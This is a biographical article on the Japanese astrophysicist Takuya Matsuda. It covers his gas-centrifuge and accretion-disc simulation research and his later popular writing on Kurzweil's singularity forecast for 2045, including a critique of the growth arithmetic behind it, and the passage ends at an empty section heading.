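# Takuya Matsuda: from astrophysics at Kobe University to advocacy of the technological singularity in Japan

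## Matsuda's career at Kyoto and Kobe

Takuya Matsuda (松田卓也, born in Osaka in 1943) is a Japanese theoretical astrophysicist and professor emeritus of Kobe University. Astronomers know him mainly for computer simulations of gas flowing around pairs of stars. After retiring in 2006, he also became known as one of the first people to explain the technological singularity to the Japanese public, through a 2013 book and later a discussion forum. He has argued that Japan should try to build its own superintelligence.

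The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is the predicted point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and nobody can foresee what follows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, whereas narrow AI serves one purpose. A superintelligence is an intelligence far greater than any human's. Matsuda uses the word for both machines and people who enhance themselves with machines.

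In *Takuya Matsuda*, CODE BLUE's page for a keynote he gave at a computer-security conference in 2015, Matsuda described the singularity as the time when researchers develop a superintelligence and science and technology then advance exponentially. He took his dates from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts AI of human capacity by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he proposed calling the years before 2045 the "Pre-Singularity". He acknowledged that only narrow AI existed at the time, but he expected even narrow AI to put people out of work.

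### Physics under Chushiro Hayashi

Matsuda went from Kitano high school in Osaka to the Faculty of Science at Kyoto University in 1961. He began a master's course in physics in 1965 and a doctoral course in 1967, and received his doctorate in 1970, according to the CV that CODE BLUE printed with the keynote. His author record in INSPIRE, a database of physics papers, lists Chushiro Hayashi as his supervisor.

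Hayashi (1920–2010) was one of the leading Japanese astrophysicists of the twentieth century. The Hayashi track, the path that a young low-mass star follows on a plot of brightness against surface temperature, is named after him. The path is almost vertical because the star grows several times fainter as it contracts, while its surface temperature stays roughly the same.

Hayashi's laboratory worked on fusion as well as astronomy. In 1957, after Japan had lifted its ban on atomic research, he took up a new chair of "nuclear energy studies" at Kyoto, which committed him to both astrophysics and the physics of fusion plasmas. Kimura's *Fusion Science of Early Days in Kyoto University* describes the textbook on nuclear fusion that came out of this period, with a "heaven" part by the physicist Sachio Hayakawa and an "earth" part by Hayashi. Hayashi remained a professor at Kyoto until 1984, according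 to the chronology of Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science (NIFS).

Students in the laboratory seem to have had a good deal of freedom. The cosmologist Humitaka Sato, a graduate student there from 1960, joined its staff as an assistant in 1964, according to the career summary in *佐藤文隆氏ロングインタビュー 第1回* (高橋), the first part of a long interview by Keitaro Takahashi of Kumamoto University. In a later part, *佐藤文隆氏ロングインタビュー 第3回* (高橋, 2023), Sato recalled that Hayashi and the other staff gave him little direct guidance and that he had to look for his own research topics. This was a few years before Matsuda's time, so it is only indirect evidence about Matsuda's training.

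In 1969, a year before Matsuda's doctorate, Sato and Matsuda helped write a study of how the temperature of a primordial gas cloud, made of hydrogen and helium left over from the Big Bang, changes as the cloud collapses. A cloud has to lose heat before it can break up into stars, and without heavier elements it has few ways to do so, mainly radiation from hydrogen molecules. Most of the work is about how gas moves, compresses, heats and cools, which was good preparation for Matsuda's next job.

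### An astrophysicist among aeronautical engineers

In 1970 Matsuda became an assistant professor in Kyoto's Department of Aeronautical Engineering, and in 1973 an associate professor. He stayed for twenty-two years. This looks like a change of profession, but the physics hardly changed. Three statements govern the flow of any ordinary gas: it conserves mass, it conserves energy, and it accelerates according to the forces on it. With friction left out, the last of these is

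ρ Dv/Dt = −∇p + f

where ρ is the density of the gas, Dv/Dt the acceleration of a small parcel of it, −∇p the push from high pressure toward low, and f any other force per unit of volume.

Engineers and astronomers differ mostly in the forces they include in f. It is close to zero for air passing over a wing. For gas in a spinning cylinder, viewed in a frame that rotates with the cylinder, f includes the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which deflects anything that moves in a rotating frame. For gas around two orbiting stars, viewed in a frame that rotates with the stars, f includes the same two forces plus the gravity of both stars. The flows differ enormously in size, but size alone matters little because their behaviour depends on ratios such as the Mach number (the speed of the gas divided by the speed of sound).

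Matsuda's work in the 1970s was on the gas centrifuge, a spinning cylinder that separates isotopes, atoms of one element with slightly different masses, and is used mainly to enrich uranium. The rotation pushes heavier molecules outward, so the gas near the wall contains slightly more of the heavy isotope than the gas near the axis. Because the difference is small, engineers add a slow circulation along the length of the cylinder, up at one radius and down at another, which gathers the heavier gas toward one end and the lighter gas toward the other. They can drive this circulation by keeping one end plate warmer than the other.

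In *Thermally driven flow in a gas centrifuge with an insulated side wall* (1976), Matsuda, Hashimoto and Takeda calculated this circulation for an upright cylinder whose top plate is slightly warmer than its bottom plate. They assumed that both plates conduct heat perfectly and that the side wall conducts none. They treated the circulation as a small disturbance of gas rotating rigidly with the cylinder, which made the equations linear. They then divided the gas into a broad inner core, where friction has little effect, and thin layers along the walls, where its effect is significant, and matched the solutions where these regions meet.

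Insulating the side wall turned out to matter in one place and not in another. The up-and-down flow in the core was the same as with a conducting wall, because the thin layers on the two end plates control it completely by drawing gas in and pushing it out. Along the side wall, in what specialists call the Stewartson layers, the insulation strongly suppressed the closed circulation, and this in turn altered the temperature of the core. How far the effect goes depends on a single number:

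(γ − 1) · Pr · G₀ / (4γ · E^(1/3))

Here γ is the ratio of the gas's two specific heats, and γ − 1 reflects how much the gas warms under compression. Pr, the Prandtl number, compares how readily the gas spreads momentum with how readily it spreads heat. G₀ is the square of the Mach number at the cylinder's rim, and E, the Ekman number, compares friction with rotation. For a gas like air (γ = 1.4, Pr = 0.7) in a cylinder with G₀ = 1 and E = 10⁻⁶, the expression equals 5. Faster rotation raises this value by increasing G₀ and reducing E.

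*The structure of the Stewartson layers in a gas centrifuge. Part 2* (Matsuda and Takeda, 1978) covers a related problem, governed by the same number, in which the end plates and the side wall rotate at slightly different speeds. The mathematician Keith Stewartson had solved this in 1957 for an incompressible fluid and found that the disturbance stays inside the thin layers at the side wall. Matsuda and Takeda found that in a gas, if the wall is insulated, the flow in these layers couples so strongly to the core that it drags the core along.

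These two papers were part of a long series. The *Takuya Matsuda* page on the MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, lists seven of his papers on rotating gases in the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* between 1974 and 1983. He also wrote for nuclear engineers. The references in Matsuda and Takeda include his 1975 article on isotope separation and two short notes from 1976 that propose new kinds of centrifuge, so he was also interested in the design of the machine.

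Lists of Matsuda's publications can include work by other researchers who share his name. The one in the MaRDI portal includes a 2011 paper on cracks in piezoelectric ceramics that is almost certainly by a different Takuya Matsuda, and an automatic citation count could easily include such papers too. The centrifuge papers of 1976 and 1978 are clearly his, since both give the address of Kyoto's aeronautics department.

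The 1978 paper also gives a temporary address at the Department of Applied Mathematics and Astronomy, University College, Cardiff. This fits his CV from CODE BLUE, which lists an undated affiliate professorship at the "University of Wales College of Cardiff". The college took that name only in 1988, so either the CV uses the later name for his stay in the 1970s or he held a second appointment there.

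Matsuda probably could not apply his centrifuge results directly to stars, because they depend on what happens at a solid wall, and a disc of gas around a star has no wall. His working knowledge of rotating, compressible gas did carry over. He was still writing on the subject in 2004, by then as part of his research on accretion discs, the rotating discs of gas that spiral inward onto a star or black hole. "On Kinetic Theory Viscosity in Rotating Gas" appeared that year in *Progress of Theoretical Physics*.

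### Research grants and the move to Kobe

Matsuda's public research grants shifted to astronomy while he was still in the engineering faculty. *MATSUDA Takuya*, his entry in Japan's national research grant database, KAKEN, lists 32 projects that started between 1986 and 2010. He led 17 of them.

| Years | Subject of the projects Matsuda led | University |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Gas falling onto a compact object in a close double star | Kyoto |
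| 1988 | Changes in the spin of X-ray pulsars | Kyoto |
| 1988 | Cosmic jets | Kyoto |
| 1989 | Gas falling onto a compact object in a double star, in three dimensions | Kyoto |
| 1989, 1990, 1991 | Instability of the expanding shell in a supernova (three grants) | Kyoto |
| 1991 | Interstellar clouds and the formation of planetary systems | Kyoto |
| 1991–92 | Gas flow in a close double star, in three dimensions | Kyoto, Kobe |
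| 1993 | Three-dimensional structure of accretion discs | Kobe |
| 1993–94 | Instability in gas captured from a stellar wind | Kobe |
| 1995 | Capture of a stellar wind, simulated on a Voronoi mesh | Kobe |
| 1996 | Accretion discs and capture of a stellar wind | Kobe |
| 1998, 1999 | Structure of the Magellanic Clouds (two grants) | Kobe |
| 1998–2000 | Spiral shocks in accretion discs, compared with observations | Kobe |
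| 2001–04 | Accretion discs simulated by a Monte Carlo method | Kobe |

Ten of the seventeen are about gas falling onto or circling a star, and nearly all seventeen are simulations. None of the 32 projects is about AI.

Two grants from Matsuda's Kyoto years clearly show the link between his astrophysics and engineering. In 1987 he took part in a project led by Ryuji Ishii, also at Kyoto, on the instability of free jets, which are streams of gas released from a nozzle into open surroundings. The following year he had his own grant to simulate cosmic jets, the narrow streams that some stars and black holes shoot into space. The Japanese project titles in KAKEN's *松田 卓也* are similar, with 自由噴流 (free jet) in the first and 宇宙ジェット (cosmic jet) in the second. The keywords for his projects include supersonic flow, the Euler equations, which describe frictionless gas flow, and SS 433, a double star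 with a famous pair of jets.

The supernova grants are of the same kind. Their keywords include the Rayleigh–Taylor instability and the supernova that astronomers saw in 1987 in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. The instability appears when a light fluid pushes against a heavier one. Fingers of each fluid grow into the other, and the two mix. This can mix the layers of an exploding star.

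In 1992 Matsuda moved to Kobe University as a professor in the Department of Earth and Planetary Sciences. His own grants there were still mostly for work on double stars, but he also joined colleagues who studied planets. KAKEN lists nine projects that he shared with Yoshitsugu Nakagawa, more than with anyone else. The aim of one, in 2005–06, at the end of Matsuda's time at Kobe, was to develop the "Kyoto model" of the solar system's formation, the work of his old supervisor Hayashi's group, into a general "Kobe model" of planetary systems. Hidenori Takeda, his co-author on the centrifuge papers, shared three of the 32 projects.

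### Offices, retirement and later posts

Matsuda headed the Astronomical Society of Japan from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2004. His Japanese title was 理事長 (rijichō), literally "chief of the board of directors". In English, it appears as "administrative director" in CODE BLUE, "chairman" in the machine-translated text of Univ Journal, a newspaper about universities, and "president" in other sources.

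The confusion arises because the Astronomical Society of Japan has used two titles for its head. According to its official list (2023), the society called its first three heads 会長 (kaichō, usually "president"), the fourth to the forty-sixth rijichō, and those from the forty-seventh on kaichō again, after a change in its legal form. Matsuda was the forty-second head, and so a rijichō. "President" therefore describes his job fairly, though it translates the title loosely. "Administrative director" is misleading because it suggests a manager who works under the head of the society.

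He also held a visiting professorship at the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan, which both CODE BLUE and Univ Journal mention without dates.

Matsuda retired from Kobe in 2006 and became professor emeritus. He continued to do research, and KAKEN lists him in a 2010–12 project under Nakagawa on why Jupiter has the mass it does. He also became vice-president of the nonprofit organisation Einstein (あいんしゅたいん) and a researcher at the Nakanoshima Science Laboratory. By the time of the 2015 keynote, he was also president of Japan Skeptics, a group critical of pseudoscience, and had begun to organise the Singularity Salon.

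## Simulating gas discs around double stars

Most of the double stars Matsuda simulated are close binaries, pairs that orbit each other in hours or days. A typical case is a cataclysmic variable, in which a white dwarf (the small, dense remnant of a star like the Sun) takes gas from an ordinary companion star. Each star's gravity holds gas within a surrounding region called its Roche lobe. The two lobes touch between the stars at the L1 point. If the companion fills its lobe, gas spills through this point toward the white dwarf.

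The gas keeps the sideways motion it had from the stars' orbit, so it misses the white dwarf and forms a ring around it. In the review *Spiral waves in accretion discs* (2001), Boffin, a frequent co-author of Matsuda's, puts the ring's radius at 0.1 to 0.3 of the distance between the two stars. The ring then spreads into an accretion disc.

### The missing friction

Gas on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass m has an angular momentum per unit of mass of

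ℓ = √(G m r)

where G is the gravitational constant. A white dwarf's radius is about 0.01 of the distance between the stars. Gas that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.01 must therefore lose 78% of its angular momentum on the way. It can radiate its energy away as light, but its angular momentum has to go to other gas or to the stars.

The standard answer dates from the early 1970s, and its best-known version is by Nikolai Shakura and Rashid Sunyaev (1973). Inner gas orbits faster than outer gas, so friction between neighbouring rings holds the inner ring back and pushes the outer one forward. Angular momentum moves outward and most of the gas moves inward. Ordinary friction between molecules is too weak by several orders of magnitude, so Shakura and Sunyaev assumed that the gas is turbulent and wrote its viscosity as

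ν = α c H

where c is the speed of sound, H is half the disc's thickness, and α is a number no greater than about 1. The limit exists because an eddy cannot be larger than the disc is thick, and would produce shocks if it moved faster than sound.

This "alpha disc" works well as a description, but α is a number that astronomers fit to observations, and the model does not explain where the turbulence comes from. Discs have enormous Reynolds numbers (the ratio of a flow's momentum to its friction), which would normally mean turbulence. However, angular momentum increases outward in a disc orbiting a star, so the flow is stable by Rayleigh's criterion, a classic test for rotating flows. The model also treats the disc as perfectly round, which leaves out the companion's gravity.

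### The spiral shocks of 1986

In 1986 Matsuda, Keisuke Sawada of Kawasaki Heavy Industries' aircraft division, and the astronomer Izumi Hachisu published two papers proposing an alternative mechanism that needs no turbulence.

The companion's tidal pull distorts the gravity around the white dwarf into a slight oval. Gas that circles through the oval is squeezed and released, which sends waves inward from the disc's outer edge. Because inner gas orbits faster than outer gas, the waves wind up into a two-armed trailing spiral. In an estimate by the astrophysicist Henk Spruit, which Boffin reproduces, their amplitude grows roughly as r^(−11/16), or about fivefold over a tenfold decrease in radius. The waves steepen until they become shocks.

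The spiral pattern turns with the two stars, more slowly than the gas in the disc, so the gas keeps running into the arms. Each time it crosses a shock, it loses angular momentum and drops to a smaller orbit. The dense ridges behind the shocks pull on the two stars and transfer the lost angular momentum to the stars' orbit. In an alpha disc, by contrast, friction carries angular momentum outward through the gas itself.

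The simulations covered only the orbital plane and two stars of equal mass. They solved the Euler equations, with no viscosity, magnetic field or radiative cooling. Matsuda and his colleagues imitated cooling by lowering γ, the ratio of specific heats, to 1.2, so that the gas heated less under compression. A pair of spiral shocks formed and reached down to the edge of the hole that represented the compact star, at 0.03 of the stars' separation. Between 60% and 90% of the gas from the companion fell into the hole.

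Matsuda had tried this problem in 1974–75 with Søren-Aksel Sørensen and Sakurai. They found no spirals because their first-order numerical scheme smeared out sharp features, much as strong friction would. A second-order scheme smears them far less. Matsuda, Oka and colleagues recalled in *Gas flow in close binary star systems* that the 1986 team also began with a first-order scheme, and that the spirals appeared when they switched to a second-order one. The new scheme came out of the engineering side of Matsuda's work. Sawada, Shima and colleagues described it in *The Osher Upwind Scheme and its Application to Cosmic Gas Dynamics* (1986), published in the journal of Kyoto's engineering faculty.

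In *Is the standard accretion disc model invulnerable?* (1987), Sawada, Matsuda and colleagues used a finer grid near the star and a stellar radius of 0.01, about the size of a white dwarf. These changes answered possible objections that the earlier grid was too coarse and the "compact star" too big. A run took some 250,000 steps and three hours on a Fujitsu supercomputer. The shocks reached the new inner edge, and about two-thirds of the gas fell in. With γ = 5/3, which means no cooling, only about a third did, and at one point the disc was so disturbed that the spirals almost vanished before forming again. Sawada and colleagues could not tell whether this was real or a numerical error.

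Spruit also found spiral shocks by a nearly analytic method, so they were not just a product of one computer code. But the simulated gas was very hot, and much of the later debate is about whether the mechanism works in cooler discs.

### Why temperature matters

The angle between a spiral arm and the direction of the orbiting gas is roughly

θ ≈ arctan(1/M)

where M is the Mach number of the orbiting gas. A wave travels inward at about the speed of sound while the gas carries it around at the orbital speed, and the angle follows from the ratio of the two. Cooler gas has a lower speed of sound and so a higher M.

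θ is about 11 degrees when M = 5 and about 3 degrees when M = 20. If M is the same throughout the disc, an arm needs fewer than two turns to reach a tenth of its starting radius when M = 5, and more than seven when M = 20. Seven turns lie so close together that the spiral looks almost like a plain round disc.

The gas in the 1987 simulation had a Mach number of 4 near the compact star and at most 8 anywhere, whereas real discs in cataclysmic variables have Mach numbers of 20 to 30 or more. Tightly wound shocks are also weaker. Spruit's formula for the equivalent α, 0.013 (H/r)^(3/2), gives about 0.0004 for a disc with H/r = 0.1. Observations of dwarf novae (cataclysmic variables that repeatedly brighten) require about 0.01 in their quiet state and 0.1 to 0.3 in outburst. Spruit cautioned that a nearby companion would produce much stronger shocks than he had assumed in his formula.

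### From two dimensions to three

Some theorists doubted that the spirals would survive in a disc with real thickness, because the waves might bend upward and leave the disc before they got far inward. Early three-dimensional simulations seemed to support this view, but they represented the gas with very few particles, in one case only 1,159. In 1992 Sawada and Matsuda found spirals in three dimensions, but their simulation covered just half an orbit.

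Makita, Miyawaki and Matsuda ran a longer test in *Two and Three Dimensional Numerical Simulations of Accretion Discs*, which they circulated in 1998 and published in 2000. They divided the space around the accreting star into a grid and tried γ values of 1.01, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2. A disc with spiral shocks formed in all four cases. The arms wound more tightly at low γ, as in two dimensions, but the effect was weaker.

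A group in Moscow under Dmitri Bisikalo disagreed. In *Three-dimensional Modeling of the Matter Flow Structure in Semidetached Binary Systems*, Bisikalo, Boyarchuk and colleagues (1998) found that an envelope of gas around both stars deflects the stream flowing from the companion, so that the stream joins the disc without a shock. In related work, the group found no disc at γ = 1.2 and attributed the shocks it did see to the stream hitting the envelope rather than to the companion's tide.

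Makita and colleagues tested this by shutting off the stream after five orbits in the γ = 1.1 case. The two arms remained two orbits later, which is good evidence that the tide produces them. Makita and colleagues also pointed out that the Moscow grid cells were on average almost 240 times larger than theirs. However, their grid covered only the surroundings of the accreting star, so it left little room for an envelope around both stars.

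In *Numerical simulation of accretion discs in close binary systems* (2000), Matsuda, Makita and colleagues then included the companion's surface and started with much cooler surrounding gas. These changes brought the results somewhat closer to Bisikalo's.

| Simulation | Grid | Disc at γ = 1.2 | Stream from the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makita and colleagues | 200 × 200 × 50 | Yes, with spirals | Collides with the disc |
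| Bisikalo's group | Up to 84 × 65 × 33 | None | Joins without a shock |
| Matsuda and colleagues, 2000 | 201 × 101 × 51 | Yes, but strongly deformed | Cuts into the disc like a spear |

The 2000 simulation still gave a nearly round disc with two spiral shocks at γ = 1.01. Matsuda and colleagues left open who was right about γ = 1.2.

Part of the trouble was probably γ, a crude substitute for cooling. Sato, Sawada and colleagues told the Astronomical Society of Japan in 2004 that they had calculated the radiation explicitly, at least in the vertical direction. Their spiral shocks were stronger than those in the low-γ runs, and the stream did not cut into the disc. An independent simulation in *Doppler Tomograms from Hydrodynamical Models of Dwarf Nova Disks* (2003) also produced shocks in three dimensions, although with three arms in places where the two-dimensional model had two. So the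 finding of spiral shocks held up well, but the stream's behaviour depended on how each group treated heat.

### IP Pegasi

No telescope of the time could resolve a disc in a cataclysmic variable, so the first observational evidence came from an indirect method, Doppler tomography. Gas moving toward the Earth shifts its light to shorter wavelengths, and gas moving away shifts it to longer ones. As the binary turns, the speed of each patch of gas along the line of sight traces a sine curve:

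V(φ) = −Vx cos φ + Vy sin φ

Here φ is the angle through which the binary has turned, and Vx and Vy are the patch's two velocity components in a frame that turns with the stars. A computer combines spectra taken at many values of φ to calculate how much light comes from gas at each velocity, much as a CT scanner builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles. Because the resulting map plots velocity instead of position, a round disc appears as an inside-out ring, with the fast-moving innermost gas at the outer edge. A spiral in the disc still appears as a spiral.

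In *Spiral structure in the accretion disc of the binary IP Pegasi*, Steeghs, Harlaftis and Horne (1997) applied this to a dwarf nova whose two stars orbit each other every 3.8 hours. They used 15 spectra from one night in August 1993, a day after an outburst began. The map showed two spiral arms about four times as bright as the rest of the disc, with speeds falling from 700 to 500 km/s along each arm. Steeghs and colleagues called it the first convincing evidence of spiral structure in such a disc, and cited the 1986 work among the predictions. They did not think spiral shocks moved most of the angular momentum in the inner disc.

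Matsuda, Makita and colleagues quickly compared their simulations with the maps and reported good agreement in *Spiral Structure in IP Peg*. But the simulated discs had Mach numbers below 10, and other researchers found that only such unrealistically hot discs gave spirals as open as the observed ones. In autumn 1998 Makita and Matsuda reported that in three dimensions, with IP Pegasi's actual mass ratio, even cool discs had fairly open arms. Boffin added that a disc in outburst is hotter and larger, which brings its edge closer to the companion. That would explain why the spirals show up in outburst and generally not between outbursts.

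Ogilvie's *Tidally distorted accretion discs in binary stars* offers another explanation for the map. The companion's tide thickens two sectors of the outer disc, which then stick up and catch light from the hot centre. These sectors would glow in a two-armed pattern even without strong shocks. Both explanations involve the tide, and a velocity map alone cannot easily distinguish them. The nature of the arms was "still controversial" in 2015, according to the review *Doppler tomography in fusion plasmas and astrophysics*. IP Pegasi is therefore strong evidence for tidal structure in discs, but much weaker evidence that shocks drive the gas inward.

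### Spiral shocks against magnetic turbulence

The main rival to spiral shocks dates from 1991, when Steven Balbus and John Hawley showed that a weak magnetic field makes a disc unstable. The field connects neighbouring parcels of gas like a spring. The inner parcel orbits faster and stretches the spring, which pulls the inner parcel back and the outer one forward. The inner parcel loses angular momentum and sinks to an orbit where it moves faster still, so the spring stretches further and the gas becomes turbulent. This gave the alpha disc the source of turbulence it had lacked.

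In 2000, Matsuda and colleagues described this work as one of the most popular models. Yet in 2004 he and colleagues wrote that efforts to show that discs are unstable had failed. This was true only of discs without magnetic fields, and the claim made the case for spiral shocks look stronger than it was.

Magnetic turbulence is now the accepted explanation for dwarf novae in outburst. Between outbursts the gas is too cold and too weakly ionised for it to work well, so spiral shocks remained a possible explanation for that phase. Van den Bossche, Lesur and Dubus (2023), in *Spiral-wave-driven accretion in quiescent dwarf novæ*, tested them at realistic Mach numbers of 80 to 370. The equivalent α started high, fell over tens of orbits to about 0.0001, which is a hundred times too small, and was still falling when the runs ended. One run with a very light companion levelled off at 0.001 to 0.002,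 still too low. The simulations were two-dimensional and kept the gas at a constant temperature, but a more detailed model would have to change the result a great deal to make up the shortfall.

Researchers have since turned to magnetic winds, which remove angular momentum from the disc's surface, as in the three-dimensional simulations of *Magnetic winds in resistive compact binary discs* (2026). *Accreting White Dwarfs* (2026), a review, says spiral shocks are limited to Mach numbers below about 10, but that what drives accretion in these systems is "far from settled".

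The mechanism works better in hot, thick discs. In simulations of stars embedded in the gas around a galaxy's central black hole, *Accretion of AGN Stars under Influence of Disk Geometry* (2025), Mach numbers are 5 or less, and spiral shocks are the likely cause of an equivalent α above 0.1. In *Disk draining in LIGO progenitor black hole binaries* (2025), a disc around one black hole drains more slowly without the shocks raised by its companion. *Angular Momentum Transport in Protoplanetary Disks* (2026) includes spiral shocks among several processes that operate in planet-forming discs. Matsuda and his colleagues were right that tides can drive gas inward without turbulence, though probably wrong to expect this to replace the standard model in cataclysmic variables.

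### Stars that move through gas

Matsuda's other main subject was the capture of gas by a star moving through it, known as Bondi–Hoyle–Lyttleton accretion after the three theorists who worked it out in the 1930s and 1940s. This happens in binaries where the companion blows off a wind but does not fill its Roche lobe. A star of mass m moving at speed v, well above the speed of sound, captures roughly the gas that would pass within R = 2Gm/v² of it. The gas streams around both sides, collides behind the star, loses its sideways motion and falls back. The star captures gas at a rate of about πR²ρv, where ρ is the gas density, so halving the speed increases the rate eightfold. Matsuda, Inoue and Sawada (1987) were interested in X-ray pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars that take gas from a companion. A disc fed through the L1 point explains why some of these pulsars steadily spin up, but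 others alternately speed up and slow down. Wind capture is a natural candidate to explain the second group because it can be unstable. In two-dimensional simulations, the wake behind the star can swing from side to side, and the gas then circles the star first in one direction and then in the other.

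## Science writing, criticism of pseudoscience and the 2045 problem

Matsuda also wrote for general readers. His CODE BLUE CV lists "Relativistic Cosmology" and "Mistake-filled Physics", a book about common errors in physics. An earlier book, 正負のユートピア (roughly "Positive and Negative Utopias"), was about the future of humanity, so he was interested in that subject before he wrote about the singularity.

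### Japan Skeptics

Matsuda's CV lists his interests as presentation theory, aikido and the criticism of pseudoscience. Kato (2025), in *Trusting Pseudoscience in Contemporary Japan*, defines pseudoscience as ideas that look like science but have no basis in scientific methods or evidence, and gives fortune-telling, UFOs and many health claims as examples. Japan Skeptics, which Matsuda headed, criticises such claims.

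Such groups owe much to an American campaign of the 1970s. In *The New Skepticism*, from the Italian sceptics' group CICAP, the philosopher Paul Kurtz recalled helping to draft a statement against astrology that was endorsed by 186 leading scientists, including 19 Nobel laureates. The response persuaded him that critics of the paranormal needed an organisation, so he invited several dozen of them to a conference in Amherst, New York. He wanted it to include philosophers and magicians as well as scientists.

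Matsuda took the singularity seriously, though at first he kept some distance from it. A sceptic might have dismissed it along with pseudoscience, since nobody can test a prediction about 2045 for decades.

### The 2012 article

In July 2012 Matsuda published *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"), a two-page article in the Osaka Science Museum's magazine. He expected the world population to reach 9 to 10 billion by mid-century and thought the planet could not support China and India at the living standards of Japan, America or Europe. He then turned to Ray Kurzweil, whose view of technology he called "super-optimistic" (超楽観的).

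Most of the article describes Kurzweil's predictions. He expects biotechnology to overcome nearly all diseases by mid-century. He also expects molecule-sized robots to travel through the blood, repair the body and connect the brain to outside computers. People enhanced this way would have more than a trillion times the intelligence of all humanity today, and would eventually rule the universe. In this account, AI is not an enemy, because people merge with it.

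Matsuda also explained the Turing test, in which a person questions a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a human. He presented it as a test of consciousness and said Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass it in the mid-2020s. In 2014 Matsuda gave the date as 2029.

Matsuda wrote the last part in his own voice, and it is much darker. The US was then fighting in Afghanistan and Pakistan with drones under human control. Matsuda wrote that the US military was researching drones that would fly themselves, decide when to fire, refuel automatically, and perhaps stay in the air for months on nuclear power. He warned that people would have no way to resist such robots if the robots turned against them, and called this a "dangerous sign".

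### The 2013 book

Six months later Matsuda expanded the subject into a 223-page paperback with seven chapters, *2045年問題* (2013), subtitled "The day computers surpass humanity".

| Chapter | Subject | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the singularity is | Kurzweil's law; *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Ghost in the Shell*, *The Matrix* |
| 2 | Supercomputers | Weather forecasts, astrophysical simulation, growth in speed |
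| 3 | Interfaces | Voice input, brain waves, displays on the retina |
| 4 | AI research | American and European brain projects, machine consciousness |
| 5 | Life after the singularity | Copying minds into computers, four scenarios |
| 6 | Jobs | Traders, lawyers, call centres, the gap between rich and poor |
| 7 | Whether computers can save humanity | Resource limits, energy, surveillance, military use |

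The second chapter is the closest to Matsuda's own research. He explains what a computer is and how a program works, then discusses weather forecasting and why simulations need fast computers. He then turns to simulation in astrophysics and ends by describing a ten-million-fold increase in processing speed over twenty years, which is a doubling about every ten months. At this rate, the three-hour run his group made on a Fujitsu supercomputer for their 1987 disc paper would take about a thousandth of a second twenty years later. The real gain for any one program would be smaller, because much of the increase came from linking many processors, and some calculations are hard to divide among them.

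The last chapter returns to the resource problem that opened the 2012 article. Matsuda discusses *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and considers a shrinking society and a new Stone Age as possible futures. He also asks whether computers could prevent such a collapse, which makes AI a possible remedy as well as a danger.

The title recalls the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed. In an article on the singularity, Masayuki Hiroguchi of Ricoh Japan compared the two and expected the 2045 problem to have a far greater impact. The label also appeared in law journals. 羽田野 (2016) began *SINGULARITYと法* with a section on the "2045 problem" and asked whether lawyers and traditional legal methods would still have a role after the singularity.

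### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every one to two years. If C₀ is the computing power that a fixed sum buys now and T is the doubling time, then after t years the same sum buys

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

Kurzweil goes further, applying exponential growth to technology in general and even to the evolution of the universe. He also argues that progress speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next, so T should get shorter over time. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

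In January 2015, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published a special issue on the singularity. In the introduction, the issue's editor, Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University, quoted Kurzweil's figures for 2045. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵. He equates that with about a billion times all human intelligence today. This implies 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity, or about 10¹⁶ for one brain.

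A chart in Matsuda's 2012 article allows a rough test of these numbers. It plots the computing power that $1,000 bought between 1900 and 2000, on a scale from one-millionth of a calculation per second to 10 billion. If growth covered the whole scale, power rose by a factor of 10¹⁶ in a century, or about 53 doublings, one every 1.88 years. The table starts from 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2000 and uses this doubling time throughout.

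| Doubling time | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045 | $1,000 matches one brain | $1,000 matches all of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2040 | 2106 |
| 1.88 years (chart average) | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2037 | 2100 |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2020 | 2053 |
| 10 months | 10²⁶ | 2017 | 2045 |

The starting value is the top of the chart's scale, so the true dates are probably somewhat later. Moore's law alone does not lead to Kurzweil's figure for 2045. At the twentieth century's average rate of improvement, $1,000 would buy about one 600-millionth of the computing power he predicts for that year. His date requires a doubling every ten months on average, so the doubling time has to shrink. The supercomputers in Matsuda's chapter also doubled in speed every ten months, but they grew larger and more expensive too, so their speed per dollar rose more slowly.

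Matsuda's other chart is weaker evidence. It plots major events in the history of the universe, life and technology by how long ago each happened and how long until the next one. The points fall roughly on a straight line, and Matsuda noted that extending the line gives innovations every few minutes or seconds by the middle of this century. But if an event happened 100 years ago and the next one is also in the past, the gap between them cannot exceed 100 years. Recent events therefore have short gaps whether or not progress is speeding up. A similar chart drawn in 1900 would also have shown gaps shrinking toward 1900.

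A more general objection is that past trends may not continue. Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University who had interviewed Kurzweil for the broadcaster NHK, wrote in the same magazine issue that Kurzweil builds a model from past progress and uses it to predict the future. Tokuda also recalled a warning from Peter Freeman, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, that a slowdown in information technology could slow every other technology. The feedback that Kurzweil relies on to accelerate progress could therefore also slow it.

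Matsuda made much the same objection to industrial growth, which he thought would end because resources run out. Chip factories and data centres need energy and materials too, so he needed a reason to expect computing to escape these limits. In 2014 he sensibly advised readers not to take the year 2029 too strictly, but this does not answer the objection to the law itself.

### The 2014 paper: collapse or transformation

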